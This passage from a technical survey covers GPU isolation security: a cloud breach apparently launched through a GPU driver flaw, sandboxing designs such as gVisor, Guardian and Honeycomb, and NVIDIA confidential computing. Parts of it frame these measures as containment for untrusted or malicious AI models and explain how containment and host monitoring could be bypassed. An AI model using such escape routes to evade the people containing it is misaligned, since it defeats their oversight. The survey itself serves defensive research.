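According to 차, NHN Cloud now believes that the intrusion spread from Gwangju to its data centre in Pangyo and led to the leak at Payco. The company is still investigating the extent of the damage. Payco said in its notice that attackers exploited a software flaw in an infrastructure service it uses, gained administrator rights and installed malware in the area that manages servers, but it did not name the provider.

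The attackers stole the data on the day NHN Cloud confirmed the breach, six days after the first known attempt. The published timeline doesn't include the hour of the confirmation, so the attackers may still have been taking data after the company knew about them.

The effect on other customers is less clear. NHN Cloud found signs that some virtual servers on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with outside addresses. Faisal reports that the company also said the content of services on those servers had been exposed, but ThreatRoundup's summary of the same notice mentions only the outside communication. Such traffic is a reason to investigate but does not prove that data left the servers.

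### Which flaw, and how the attackers reached the hypervisors

NHN Cloud has not identified the driver flaw or the driver version. ThreatRoundup lists five high-severity driver flaws that NVIDIA published on 30 September 2026, two months before the first known intrusion attempt, but says it is unknown whether the attackers used any of them. This matters for judging NHN Cloud's defences because prompt updates would not have stopped an attack through a flaw that NVIDIA did not yet know about.

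On 7 December, the day after NHN Cloud's notice, NVIDIA announced CVE-2026-65152, the Linux driver flaw described earlier that lets a local user alter read-only memory shared with the host. There is currently no evidence that the attackers used it, and the accounts of the breach do not mention it, though such a flaw could help an attacker in a container. According to KBY Technologies, NHN Cloud did not link the breach to the Container Toolkit flaws either.

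东方财富网's *英伟达GPU驱动漏洞成突破口 韩国云厂商称数据中心遭网络攻击* (2026) says that the attackers used the driver flaw to enter an internal container environment and then compromised the hypervisor. The first step is also puzzling, because an attacker must already be running a program that can call the driver, so a driver flaw normally helps them get out of a container rather than into one. The attackers may have rented a container and used the flaw to reach others on the same machine, or they may have broken into an application first. It is unclear from the public accounts what happened.

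NHN Cloud has also not explained how the attackers got from the containers to the hypervisors. The containers may have shared a kernel with a hypervisor. KVM, for example, is part of the Linux kernel, so on a machine that ran both containers and KVM guests, a single driver flaw could give an attacker control of all of them. Alternatively, the attackers may have stolen credentials from a container or its host and used them to log in to the hypervisors through the company's management systems.

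The company's response gives some support to the second explanation. According to ThreatRoundup, NHN Cloud shut off access to a compromised management tool and revoked privileges that it believed had leaked. The spread to Pangyo also suggests that the attackers had more than a driver flaw, which gives control only of the machine where that driver runs. To reach another data centre, they had to cross the company's network, either with stolen credentials or by attacking further machines. They could still have escaped directly through the driver in Gwangju and obtained the credentials that way.

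However the attackers got there, malware on a hypervisor can reach every guest that the hypervisor runs, including guests that don't use a GPU. A payment service has little obvious need for a GPU, but if NHN Cloud's account is right, the attack on the payment service's data began with a GPU driver flaw in another city.

### How much the breach proves

The NHN Cloud breach is evidence that GPU drivers are a danger outside the laboratory. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2017 about the driver's complicated attack surface, and NHN Cloud has now named GPU drivers as the way into its systems. The breach is weaker evidence that GPUs undermine virtual machines, because nobody has shown that the attackers used a GPU to cross from a guest to a hypervisor. The company's account doesn't mention GPU firmware or shared memory, so the breach is not evidence about either.

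NHN Cloud's statement makes the breach a publicly confirmed attack, whereas in the two demonstrations from 2025, researchers found the flaws and reported them. The news reports do not call the breach the first of its kind, and that would be difficult to establish because providers may not notice such an attack, or may fix the damage without naming the cause. NHN Cloud took six days to confirm this one.

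차 also reports criticism of NHN Cloud's spending on security, which fell from 4.5% of revenue in 2023 to 3.01% in 2025. The amount spent rose slightly, from about 6.4 billion won to 6.5 billion, because revenue grew by 52.8%. The share was still higher than at its two main Korean competitors, Naver Cloud and KT Cloud. Security staff fell from 38.8 to 37.8 full-time positions, while both competitors hired more. Security spending and staffing therefore did not keep pace with the company's growth, but we cannot tell from these figures whether more staff would have prevented the breach. Some people have also suggested that the attackers used ARTEX, an AI-based tool for testing a network's defences, but this is unconfirmed.

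NHN Cloud has since isolated the machines used in the attack, applied patches and replaced credentials. It also published two outside addresses linked to the attackers and asked customers to search their records for traffic to them. KBY Technologies warns that finding no such traffic does not prove a customer was unaffected, because the attackers may have used other addresses. Malware on the hypervisor could also read a guest's memory without sending anything through the guest's network connection, so a customer's own records could miss it.

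## Sandboxes for untrusted GPU code

In 2017, Babcock and colleagues tentatively suggested two ways to contain a program that needs a GPU, which were to check and limit the program's calls to the GPU and to modify an open-source driver so that it exposes less to attackers. They did not expect ordinary sandboxes or virtual machines to contain a superintelligent system. They classed these tools as "light containment", cheap and convenient enough for everyday research, and advised combining different kinds so that a flaw in one would not compromise the whole system.

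Google now uses the first idea in a commercial product. Researchers have also built tools that check the GPU program itself, and some operators avoid a shared driver by giving each workload its own virtual machine.

### Filtering calls to the driver

gVisor is a sandbox for containers that Google developed. A program in an ordinary container calls the host's kernel directly. Under gVisor, those calls go to a process called the *sentry*, which acts as the sandbox's kernel and turns to the host's kernel only when it has to. A filter also limits the calls that the sentry itself can make, so an attacker who takes over the sentry still can't reach most flaws in the host's kernel.

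GPU calls get less protection, because gVisor does not reimplement NVIDIA's driver. gVisor's *GPU Support* describes a component called nvproxy that handles each call as follows:

1. The program sends a request to what looks like one of NVIDIA's device files.

2. nvproxy looks for the request's command in a list for the installed driver version. If the command isn't there, the request goes no further.

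3. nvproxy copies the request into the sentry's memory and replaces any memory addresses and file references that are valid only inside the sandbox.

4. The sentry makes the same call to the host's driver and returns the result.

The developers compiled the list by running many GPU programs and seeing which calls they needed, so an attacker cannot reach a flaw in a driver feature that none of those programs used. *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor* (Perot, 2023) announced the first GPU support in June 2023, when the developers had tested only some programs built on PyTorch, a machine-learning framework. gVisor now runs most CUDA programs, along with some graphics and video software, but each addition lengthens the list and exposes more of the driver.

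If a flaw is in a call that gVisor allows, gVisor passes the attack through. For example, one of the two bugs that Quarkslab found was in the driver's module for unified virtual memory, whose device file gVisor exposes. Whether an attacker could reach the bug would depend on whether gVisor allows the exact call that triggers it. gVisor also does not check the buffers that the GPU uses for DMA. Call filtering would probably not have stopped GPUBreach, which used an ordinary CUDA program to flip bits.

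gVisor therefore tells operators to keep NVIDIA's driver up to date, but its own design can delay this. NVIDIA changes the format of driver calls between releases without notice, so nvproxy needs separate rules for each version. When NVIDIA publishes an urgent fix, an operator has to wait until gVisor supports the new driver or force a combination that the developers do not support.

gVisor doesn't try to separate tenants on the same GPU either. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the original design proposal, lists extra isolation between GPU workloads as a "non-goal". Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, the guide to the company's managed version, accordingly tells customers not to let sandboxed workloads take turns on a GPU. The performance cost is small, since gVisor describes the overhead as negligible, but a customer who follows this advice loses the savings from time-sharing.

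OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for AI agents, also lets untrusted code use a GPU. The sandbox's limits on files, network connections and system calls still apply when a GPU is added. However, the GPU device is then available inside the container, so the agent's code can send requests to the host's driver.

### Guardian: keeping a program inside its own range of memory

A call filter does not control what a GPU program does once it is running. GPU page tables normally keep programs apart, but several research systems for running programs side by side put them in one address space, so the page tables no longer separate them. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service protects each program's memory, but *Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024) found that when one program made an illegal access, the service shut down along with every other program using it.

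Guardian adds the missing separation in software:

1. Before a program runs, a tool extracts its code in PTX, NVIDIA's portable assembly language, and inserts two instructions before every access to GPU memory. NVIDIA's closed libraries also contain PTX, so the tool can modify them without their source code.

2. A trusted manager process gives each tenant one unbroken range of GPU memory.

3. The tenant's CUDA calls go to the manager, the only process with access to the GPU. The manager checks that any copy stays within the tenant's range, and it launches only the modified versions of GPU programs.

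The two inserted instructions don't test whether an address is allowed. They change it so that it can't be outside the range:

new address = (requested address AND mask) OR start of range

AND keeps a binary digit only if it is 1 in both numbers, and OR gives 1 if either digit is 1. The mask is the size of the range minus one. Suppose a tenant has 16 memory locations, numbered 32 to 47, and its program tries to write to location 50, which belongs to someone else:

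| Step | Decimal | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| Requested address | 50 | 110010 |
| Mask | 15 | 001111 |
| Requested address AND mask | 2 | 000010 |
| Start of range | 32 | 100000 |
| New address | 34 | 100010 |

The write lands on location 34, inside the tenant's own range. A legitimate request for location 37 becomes 5 after the first instruction and 37 again after the second, so a correct program runs as before, but a faulty one silently damages its own data. Guardian can instead test addresses and stop the faulty program, but a test takes 80 clock cycles, whereas the two instructions take eight.

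The method works only if the size of each range is a power of two and its starting address is a multiple of that size. A program that needs 9 gigabytes therefore has to reserve 16, which is all the memory on the RTX A4000 that Pavlidakis and colleagues used for most of their tests.

Eight extra cycles add little to an access to the GPU's main memory, which takes 220 to 350 cycles. If all the data is in the fastest cache, where an access takes 28 cycles, the overhead approaches 30%. For neural networks in PyTorch and Caffe, an older framework, the total overhead was 4% to 12%, averaging 9%. This includes the time spent passing every CUDA call through the manager. Programs sharing the GPU through Guardian still finished 37% faster than when they took turns, because together they used more of the chip.

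The tenants share one address space, so the inserted instructions are the main barrier between them. If the tool missed a single access, it could expose every tenant's data. PyTorch alone contains about 2.9 million instructions that read or write memory. Pavlidakis and colleagues report that the tool found and protected all of them, but they left unified memory and some less common types of memory for future work.

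Guardian also relies on programs having no other route to the GPU. It replaces NVIDIA's libraries with its own, which works for cooperative software, but a hostile program could bring its own copy of the originals or call the driver directly. The operator therefore also has to block the tenant's access to the GPU's device files. Guardian's manager then becomes the exposed component, much like NVIDIA's vGPU manager.

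Masking does not stop Rowhammer, because the attacker reads only memory within its own range. GPUThor later flipped bits on cards including the RTX A4000. Pavlidakis and colleagues also exclude side channels and denial of service.

### Honeycomb: checking a program before it runs

A program doesn't need extra instructions to guard its memory accesses if a tool can prove in advance that they are all safe. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents such a tool for an AMD desktop card, the RX 6900 XT. The tool checks the compiled machine code, so neither the tenant nor the compiler has to be trusted.

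The tool, called the *validator*, works out a formula for the address used by each instruction that accesses memory. It then calculates the lowest and highest values that the formula can produce. In one example, a program runs 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes one number of 4 bytes to an array. Together the threads can write at most

128 × 256 × 4 = 131,072 bytes

The program is safe if the array starts at least that many bytes before the end of the memory the program may write to. The starting address isn't known during validation, so the validator records this requirement as a *precondition*. At each launch, a trusted monitor checks the actual values against the precondition and blocks the launch if they don't meet it.

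This works well for machine learning because its GPU programs tend to access memory in regular patterns. The image classifier ResNet18 and the early language model BERT passed without added checks when they processed inputs. BERT and NanoGPT, a small program for training language models, ran about 2% slower under Honeycomb.

If a program uses a number from one array as an index into another, the analysis cannot determine the index's possible range, which depends on the data. The developer then has to add a check that runs with the program. The validator also rejects programs that jump to an address calculated while they run. More powerful proof software could accept more programs, but Mai and colleagues decided against it because a mistake in that software could let an unsafe program through. One well-known prover has about 525,000 lines of code, compared with about 32,000 for all of Honeycomb.

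Honeycomb also protects against the driver, which Guardian trusts. The driver runs in its own virtual machine, and a small hypervisor beneath it inspects its communication with the GPU. For example, the hypervisor blocks the driver from mapping one tenant's private page into another tenant's address space. AMD doesn't publish a specification for starting the card correctly, so Mai and colleagues recorded a normal start and studied the driver's source code. They found five security bugs in AMD's driver, and the driver's developers confirmed them and fixed them in Linux 5.19.

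Honeycomb relies on the GPU to verify the signature of its own firmware, which does not help if genuine firmware contains a flaw. It also assumes that an attacker can't corrupt GPU memory, and leaves Rowhammer and side channels to other defences. GPUBreach and GPUThor have since shown on NVIDIA cards that an attacker can corrupt GPU memory.

### Newer checkers and changes to the driver

Recent tools can analyze more complicated GPU programs, but their purpose is to find programmers' mistakes. *Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs* (Ghosh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) presents SCuBA, which compares the size of each block of memory with every position the program could access in it. In a fluid simulation, 256 threads each read one item from an array, but with the smallest inputs the array had only 24 items. NVIDIA's standard testing tool detects such a mistake only if someone runs the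 program with those inputs. In 20 programs, SCuBA found 45 bugs that NVIDIA's tool had missed, and it raised no false alarms. It needs the source code of both the CPU and GPU parts of a program, which a tenant might not want to provide.

The newest checker is *KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford University. A language model writes the logical statements needed for a proof, and a conventional verification program checks them. To confirm that the model has not altered the code, another step removes the statements and compares the result with the original byte for byte. KernelArmor supports features that older verifiers did not, including the GPU's special circuits for matrix arithmetic.

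Among 740 implementations of GPU workloads, KernelArmor proved 11.4% safe and reported potential bugs in 78.6%. A cloud that ran only proven programs would have rejected almost nine in ten. Honeycomb accepted ordinary machine-learning programs much more easily because its requirements are weaker. To isolate tenants, a checker only has to show that a program stays within its tenant's memory. KernelArmor also requires each access to stay within the right array, and requires threads not to interfere with one another. One program in its tests loaded eight numbers at a time from an array that could hold just one. The other seven might be in the same tenant's memory, so the bug doesn't necessarily break isolation between tenants.

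The requirement is easier to meet if an AI system writes the program with the checker's help. Chatterjee and colleagues had AI agents speed up GPU programs and correct whatever KernelArmor rejected. All 77 attempts ended with a verified program, and the verified programs kept 99% of the average speed gain. This could suit a company that runs its own AI-written code. However, the proofs hold only under stated conditions and assume that NVIDIA's libraries are correct. A cloud provider with hostile customers would have to enforce those conditions at every launch, as Honeycomb's monitor does.

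Babcock and colleagues' second idea, changing the driver, has become more practical since NVIDIA published the source code for the kernel-mode part of its driver. One option is to move most of a driver into an ordinary process, where a flaw would no longer give an attacker control of ring 0. GPU drivers stay in the kernel largely for speed, since each switch between a process and the kernel takes time.

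A driver can also enforce boundaries that new features have weakened. One feature of recent Linux kernels and NVIDIA drivers lets a GPU program directly access the main memory of the process that launched it. *GHost in the Shell*, by Roh, Choi and colleagues, describes how a hostile GPU program can use this feature to attack that process. Their defence analyzes the program in advance and uses the driver's page-fault handling to restore the separation. The attack is especially dangerous when a trusted process runs GPU code for others, as Guardian's manager does. Guardian's masking should keep such code out of the manager's memory, but it would also break programs that use the feature legitimately.

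*Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM* (2025) proposes a larger redesign of NVIDIA's driver and runtime software. MIG is currently the only way for programs to use different parts of a GPU at once without a fault in one crashing the others. According to the paper, this is mostly a software limitation, because the driver could identify which program caused a fault and stop only that one. This would limit the damage from accidental faults and some denial-of-service attacks, but giving the driver more duties would also make it a larger target.

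### One virtual machine for each workload

Giving each guest a whole GPU in passthrough also protects the host from driver flaws, because the host no longer runs the driver.

Fly.io, a cloud company that owns its hardware, sold GPUs to the public this way. It runs each customer's container inside a small virtual machine that starts in milliseconds. Its usual hypervisor is Firecracker, but Firecracker did not work well with GPUs, according to the company's launch announcement, *Fly GPUs Are Here*. Fly.io switched to Cloud Hypervisor, which is similar but supports passthrough.

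*We Were Wrong About GPUs*, a 2025 post by Fly.io, calls a GPU "just about the worst case hardware peripheral". Customers run whatever computations they like on it, and it transfers data directly to main memory and to other GPUs, outside the company's normal security boundary. Fly.io took two expensive precautions. It put GPUs in separate servers, so that an attacker who escaped from a GPU guest would not immediately be on a machine with other kinds of customers. It also paid two security firms, Atredis and Tetrel, to assess the design.

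The separate servers stood idle much more than ordinary ones because only customers who needed a GPU could use them. They are also only a partial barrier, since the intruders at NHN Cloud apparently spread from one data centre to another. An operator therefore has to restrict the network and stored credentials as well.

Matthew Braun, Fly.io's director of security, discussed the hardware in a conference talk, *Shared-GPU Security Learnings from Fly.io* (2025). According to a published summary, Braun was concerned about four things:

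- **Direct transfers over PCIe.** PCIe settings called Access Control Services can stop devices from bypassing the IOMMU in this way.

- **Stored address translations.** Some devices can keep translations from the IOMMU and mark later requests as already translated. The IOMMU may then let those requests through without checking them again, so the operator has to decide whether to trust the device.

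- **NVLink.** These links connect GPUs without using PCIe, so the IOMMU does not see the traffic. Fly.io discovered NVLink cables that data-centre staff had installed without authorization. A correct software configuration would not have revealed them.

- **Firmware.** If a guest managed to alter the card's firmware permanently, the next tenant would receive a compromised card.

Fly.io could not reduce its costs by dividing each GPU among customers. It spent months trying and failing to make NVIDIA's vGPU software work with Cloud Hypervisor, at one point editing the closed driver's binary code to make it identify Cloud Hypervisor as QEMU, a more established hypervisor. MIG alone did not help either. As far as the company could tell, MIG supplied an identifier for use with the host's driver, but a hypervisor needs a separate PCIe device to assign to a guest.

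NVIDIA had suggested easier routes, either letting Fly.io's customers share one Linux kernel or using a conventional hypervisor such as VMware's. A shared kernel would have exposed a common driver to every customer, and a conventional hypervisor would have meant giving up the fast start that was the product's main attraction.

The company concluded that its GPU product had failed mainly because most developers wanted access to a language model, not a GPU. It said that security concerns had delayed it by a couple of months, but it did not regard security as the largest direct cost. It was pleased that it had not weakened the isolation of its other products. In the 2025 post, the company promised to keep the existing GPU service, but it later told customers that the service would end on 31 July 2026, according to a notice quoted in *GPU migration*, a thread on its forum.

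*Kata Containers*, an open-source project, makes a similar design available to other operators. It runs each container in a lightweight virtual machine and works with Kubernetes, the standard software for managing containers, so customers can keep their existing container images. NVIDIA's Zvonko Kaiser discussed running GPUs this way in a 2025 talk, reported by the open-infrastructure publication Superuser. Kata can give a guest a whole GPU or one of the virtual devices into which a GPU can be divided. The second option lets guests share a GPU, but on NVIDIA hardware it brings back the vGPU manager, which has had many flaws that a guest could exploit.

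Kata also has to handle the direct transfers that concerned Braun, because large jobs depend on them for speed. It can reproduce the host's PCIe layout inside the guest so the driver can identify which GPUs and network cards can exchange data directly. The transfers don't cross a tenant boundary if all the connected devices belong to the same guest. The operator has to make sure none of those devices can also reach another tenant's device.

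Some small virtual machines do not support GPUs, including those that Google Cloud offers as an alternative to gVisor in GKE Sandbox.

### Comparing and combining the designs

| Design | Attack surface removed | Attack surface left | Cost | Can tenants share a GPU? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Most of the host's kernel; driver calls that are not on the list | Listed driver calls, GPU firmware, DMA buffers | Negligible slowdown; delays in supporting new drivers | Google advises against taking turns |
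| Guardian | Direct driver calls; GPU memory accesses outside the tenant's range | Manager, driver, firmware, side channels, Rowhammer | 9% slowdown on average; memory lost to rounding up | Yes, at the same time |
| Honeycomb | Unproven GPU programs; much of the danger from a hostile driver | Validator, monitors, firmware, side channels, Rowhammer | About 2% slowdown on language models; changes to some programs | Yes |
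| Fly.io's passthrough | Shared driver and vGPU manager | Hypervisor, IOMMU, PCIe and NVLink connections, firmware | Poorly used servers; two security assessments | No |
| Kata with a whole GPU | Shared host kernel and driver | As for Fly.io | A guest kernel and driver for each workload | No |
| Kata with a virtual GPU | Shared host kernel; the guest's direct access to the host's driver | As for Fly.io, plus the vGPU manager and side channels | As above, plus the vGPU software | Yes |

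The slowdowns are not directly comparable, because they come from different cards, programs and baselines. Guardian and Honeycomb are research prototypes. Guardian supports CUDA 11.7, which is several generations old, and Mai and colleagues had not yet turned on AMD's memory encryption for the virtual machine that contained the driver.

For an operator who mainly wants to protect the host, passthrough is the strongest of the designs already in commercial use. A driver flaw like the one Palmiotti and Lovejoy exploited on Azure would give an attacker control of only the guest. But passthrough doesn't protect anything inside the guest, so an untrusted program that takes over the guest's kernel can reach any monitoring software or model weights a researcher keeps there.

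Babcock and colleagues advise combining different tools, so an operator could run gVisor inside a guest that has its own GPU. A hostile program would first have to exploit a flaw in one of the permitted driver calls. It would then control the guest's kernel, but would still have to get past the hypervisor or the IOMMU to reach the host. The two layers fail for different reasons, so one bug is unlikely to defeat both. However, both depend on the same GPU firmware, because each layer gives the program a route to it.

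*Guillotine* (2025) proposes but does not implement a hypervisor to confine malicious AI models. A model would have no direct access to devices and would have to send every request, including those for GPUs, through memory that the hypervisor supervises.

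## Confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs

*Confidential computing* aims to keep a guest's data secret from the host, including the hypervisor and the people who run the machine. Most of the defences described so far instead protect the host, or one tenant, from untrusted code in a guest. With confidential computing, a hospital could analyse patient records on a rented GPU, or a company could run its model on another firm's hardware, without trusting the operator with the records or the weights.

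### What it protects, and from whom

Normally, a hypervisor can read all of a guest's memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP prevent this by having the CPU encrypt each protected guest's memory with a key the hypervisor never receives. Such a guest is called a *confidential virtual machine*. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protection to the GPU and requires one of these CPU features. According to NVIDIA, the H100 was the first GPU to support it.

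The design assumes an attacker who may control the hypervisor and the host's operating system, change the GPU's settings, try to install altered firmware, record traffic on the PCIe bus, or move the GPU from one guest to another. It does not try to prevent denial of service, since an operator can always switch a machine off. It also excludes attackers who open the GPU's package and probe the memory inside.

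Confidential computing would have helped in some of the earlier cases. Malware on a hypervisor, like that found at NHN Cloud, should be unable to read a confidential guest's memory. The same applies to an attacker who reaches the host through a flaw in the vGPU manager or a shared driver. Erasing the card's memory between tenants also addresses leftover data.

Confidential computing does not protect the host from a hostile guest. The host still depends on the hypervisor and the IOMMU for that, and a flaw in either is as useful to an attacker as before. It also does not protect a guest from flaws in its own software, because an attacker who breaks into a program there is already inside the protected area. It can be a disadvantage for researchers who want to contain an untrusted AI system, because the host cannot monitor the system by reading the guest's memory.

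### Starting the GPU in confidential mode

NVIDIA has published few details of the design. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced together how it works on the H100. They presented a revised version of the study, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, at the machine-learning conference MLSys in 2026. Four kinds of processor on the chip share the work:

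| Processor | Main job in confidential mode | Guest software that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first and checks the GSP's initial firmware | Kernel-mode driver |
| GSP | Agrees on encryption keys with the guest and manages the GPU | Kernel-mode driver |
| SEC2, a security processor | Checks signed commands, decrypts data and erases memory | Kernel-mode and user-mode drivers |
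| Copy engines | Move data in and out of protected memory, decrypting or encrypting it on the way | Kernel-mode and user-mode drivers |

The start-up sequence has four stages:

1. The host turns on confidential mode and resets the GPU. The GPU's firmware erases the card's memory and sets up a firewall before it enables the PCIe connection. The guest does not have to trust the host to do this correctly, because it checks the GPU's settings later.

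2. The guest's driver supplies the GSP firmware, which NVIDIA ships with it. The driver places the firmware in unprotected memory and gives its location to the FSP, which begins the chain of signature checks described earlier.

3. The driver and the GSP agree on a shared secret using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices and setting up encryption. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from it: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines. Copy engines have separate keys for each direction of travel, and for the kernel-mode and user-mode drivers. Each channel also has a counter that changes with every message, so the GPU rejects an old message if the host sends it again.

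4. The guest asks the GPU for an attestation report, a signed list of hashes of its firmware and settings. A program in the guest checks the signature and compares the hashes with values that NVIDIA has approved. If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready, and CUDA programs can run.

The signature in the last stage depends on a private key that NVIDIA burns into each GPU during manufacture. A chain of certificates links this key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The guest uses its own copy of the root certificate, so a compromised driver cannot substitute a false one. The guest also queries an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

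According to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 writes the report, but according to one of the company's presentations, the FSP does. Gu and colleagues could not determine which is correct, but customers have to trust both processors in either case.

### Protected memory and encrypted transfers

In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory, for example 90%, becomes a *compute protected region* that the host cannot access. Only the firewall protects the data in this region. The data is not encrypted, so the GPU can work on it at full speed.

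NVIDIA considers this safe against ordinary physical attacks because the H100's memory is in the same package as the processor. That argument does not apply to cards with separate memory chips, such as the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, which also has a confidential mode.

The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers, which the host could otherwise use to reconfigure the card. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the whole 16-megabyte register area of an H100, about 4.2 million positions. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. NVIDIA does not document what these registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether any expose something sensitive.

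Data has to move between the guest's encrypted memory and the GPU's protected region. In the earlier example, 14 gigabytes of model weights crossed the PCIe bus unencrypted. In confidential mode, the guest encrypts the weights and places them in a *staging buffer*, an area of main memory that the guest, the host and the GPU can all access. A copy engine fetches the encrypted weights by DMA and decrypts them inside the protected region. Results return by the same steps in reverse. The host can copy or corrupt the encrypted data in the buffer but cannot read it, and the receiver detects any change.

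This arrangement also gives the guest some protection from its own GPU. Unlike in ordinary passthrough, the CPU blocks the GPU from the guest's private memory, so a compromised GPU can reach only the shared buffers. Once the GPU's compute cores have accessed the protected region, they also can no longer access memory outside it. This restriction might hinder GPUBreach, in which a GPU program wrote to buffers in host memory, but Lin and colleagues did not test the attack in confidential mode.

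### What the host can still see

To watch the messages between the guest and the GPU, Gu and colleagues added logging to NVIDIA's open kernel-mode drivers and replaced the encryption library that CUDA uses with a version that recorded each call. They also used the hypervisor to examine the staging buffers, as a malicious operator could.

They found six paths by which data travels between guest and GPU:

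| Data path | What the encryption or signatures protect | What remains exposed to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Commands between the driver and the GSP | Contents of commands and replies | Message headers and queue positions |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Contents | Timing that hints at the size of a transfer |
| Reports of failed memory accesses | Contents | When the GPU records a new failure |
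| Unified virtual memory | Data and most commands | Queue and completion signals of the channel that sets up the others |
| Commands to erase memory | Commands, against changes only | The commands themselves and the signals that they have finished |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown | Unknown |

The first path has the most serious leak. Each message to the GSP has an encrypted body but a readable header, which shows how many slots the message uses in the queue. If it uses more than one, an attacker can identify the type of command with high accuracy. The host can also change the queue positions that mark the next message to read, so it could make the receiver skip, repeat or reorder messages, though it could not forge their contents. Gu and colleagues describe this as a possible partial loss of integrity and do not demonstrate an attack that uses it to steal a user's data.

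The timing leak in the second path is coarse. Across 4,394 transfers, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, but the smaller sizes were hard to tell apart.

The signals in the fifth path are exposed because SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it. The host could forge the signal that SEC2 has finished erasing a block of memory, and the driver might then reuse the block too early. Recent drivers have a separate key for encrypting erase commands but do not yet use it. Gu and colleagues think NVIDIA may be planning to encrypt these commands.

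The sixth path matters most to customers because it carries their prompts, model weights and programs. The researchers saw CUDA fetch the keys it would need to protect this data but could not trace how it used them. Their account of this path is therefore an informed guess about what NVIDIA's closed libraries do. They found no leak in it but could not rule one out.

Gu and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that confidential mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". They recommend encrypting the message headers and making GSP transfers take the same time whatever their size. They reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team but published no reply from the company.

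### What it costs to run a language model

Computation inside the GPU is almost as fast with confidential mode on as with it off. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's B300 at 99.8% of normal speed. The slowdown comes from moving data and commands between the guest and the GPU. On an H200, transfers into the GPU fell from about 55 gigabytes per second to 10. At those rates, the 14 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example would take 1.4 seconds to load instead of 0.25.

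A language model is loaded once, but running it also requires many small transfers for every token it produces. Software normally hides the delay by copying data while the GPU is computing. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for each copy to finish, and copies that would otherwise run in parallel run one after another.

Two other teams measured the effect on complete language-model servers. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, used a machine rented from Google Cloud. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested NVIDIA's B200. The table shows how many fewer tokens per second each server produced in confidential mode:

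| Source | GPU | Model and workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, about 1.2 requests a second | 1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, 128 requests at once | 21% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | The same, with one scheduling setting changed | 9% |
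| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests at once, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, up to 32 requests at once, modified software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |

Wang and colleagues report larger losses for the H100 than the table shows, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide the difference in speed by the slower speed. The table's percentages are relative to the normal speed, as are those of the other two teams. The time to first token on the H100 also rose, by 22% for Mistral and 28% for Qwen.

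Much of the slowdown evidently comes from software written for GPUs without confidential mode. The setting that Yin and Wang changed stops the server from trying to overlap its copies, which doesn't help in confidential mode. When both servers used this setting, the ordinary one was only about 1% faster than the confidential one. The rest of the 9% gap therefore comes from a less efficient schedule, not encryption. Yin and Wang also cut the time to load GPT-OSS-120B from 287 seconds to 8.4 by spreading the transfers over several GPU sessions.

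The two Blackwell studies disagree about the cause of the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid attribute most of it, on one widely used server program, to an extra 12 microseconds each time the guest submits work to the GPU. Yin and Wang tested the same program, ruled out the time spent submitting work, and traced the delay to small copies that need newly allocated memory. The teams used different models and different versions of the program, which might explain the disagreement. Both found that moving the waiting to a separate thread helped by letting the main program continue.

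Well-adapted software can keep the loss under 1%, but a customer who installs a standard server may see much larger losses. Training is also harder to speed up. On eight B200s, each training step for a 41-billion-parameter model took 13% longer because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data.

### What newer GPUs change

On Hopper GPUs such as the H100, confidential mode at first supported only one GPU per guest. NVIDIA later added support for several GPUs per guest, but data passing between them over NVLink remains unencrypted.

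Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic. Asad and Grunseid found that the encryption slows the links by about 10% to 18%. An operator can now divide an eight-GPU machine among several confidential guests in groups of one, two, four or eight. Yin and Wang ran two such guests side by side, each with two B300s, and found that neither could see the other's GPUs.

The host still runs the program that decides which GPUs the NVLink switches connect. A guest can check its own GPUs and the state of its links, but it cannot check this program or the routes it has set. Attestation therefore covers less of a multi-GPU system than of a single card.

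The next major change is *trusted I/O*, which would let the GPU read and write the guest's private memory directly while hardware encrypts the traffic on the PCIe bus. This would remove the staging buffers and much of their overhead, and leave fewer places where driver developers have to remember to encrypt data. But a subverted GPU could then reach the guest's private memory again, as in ordinary passthrough.

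Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still used staging buffers with NVIDIA's 590-series drivers, according to Gu and colleagues. Linux added its first support for the new method in version 6.19, released in February 2026.

### TEE.fail and other attacks on the CPU

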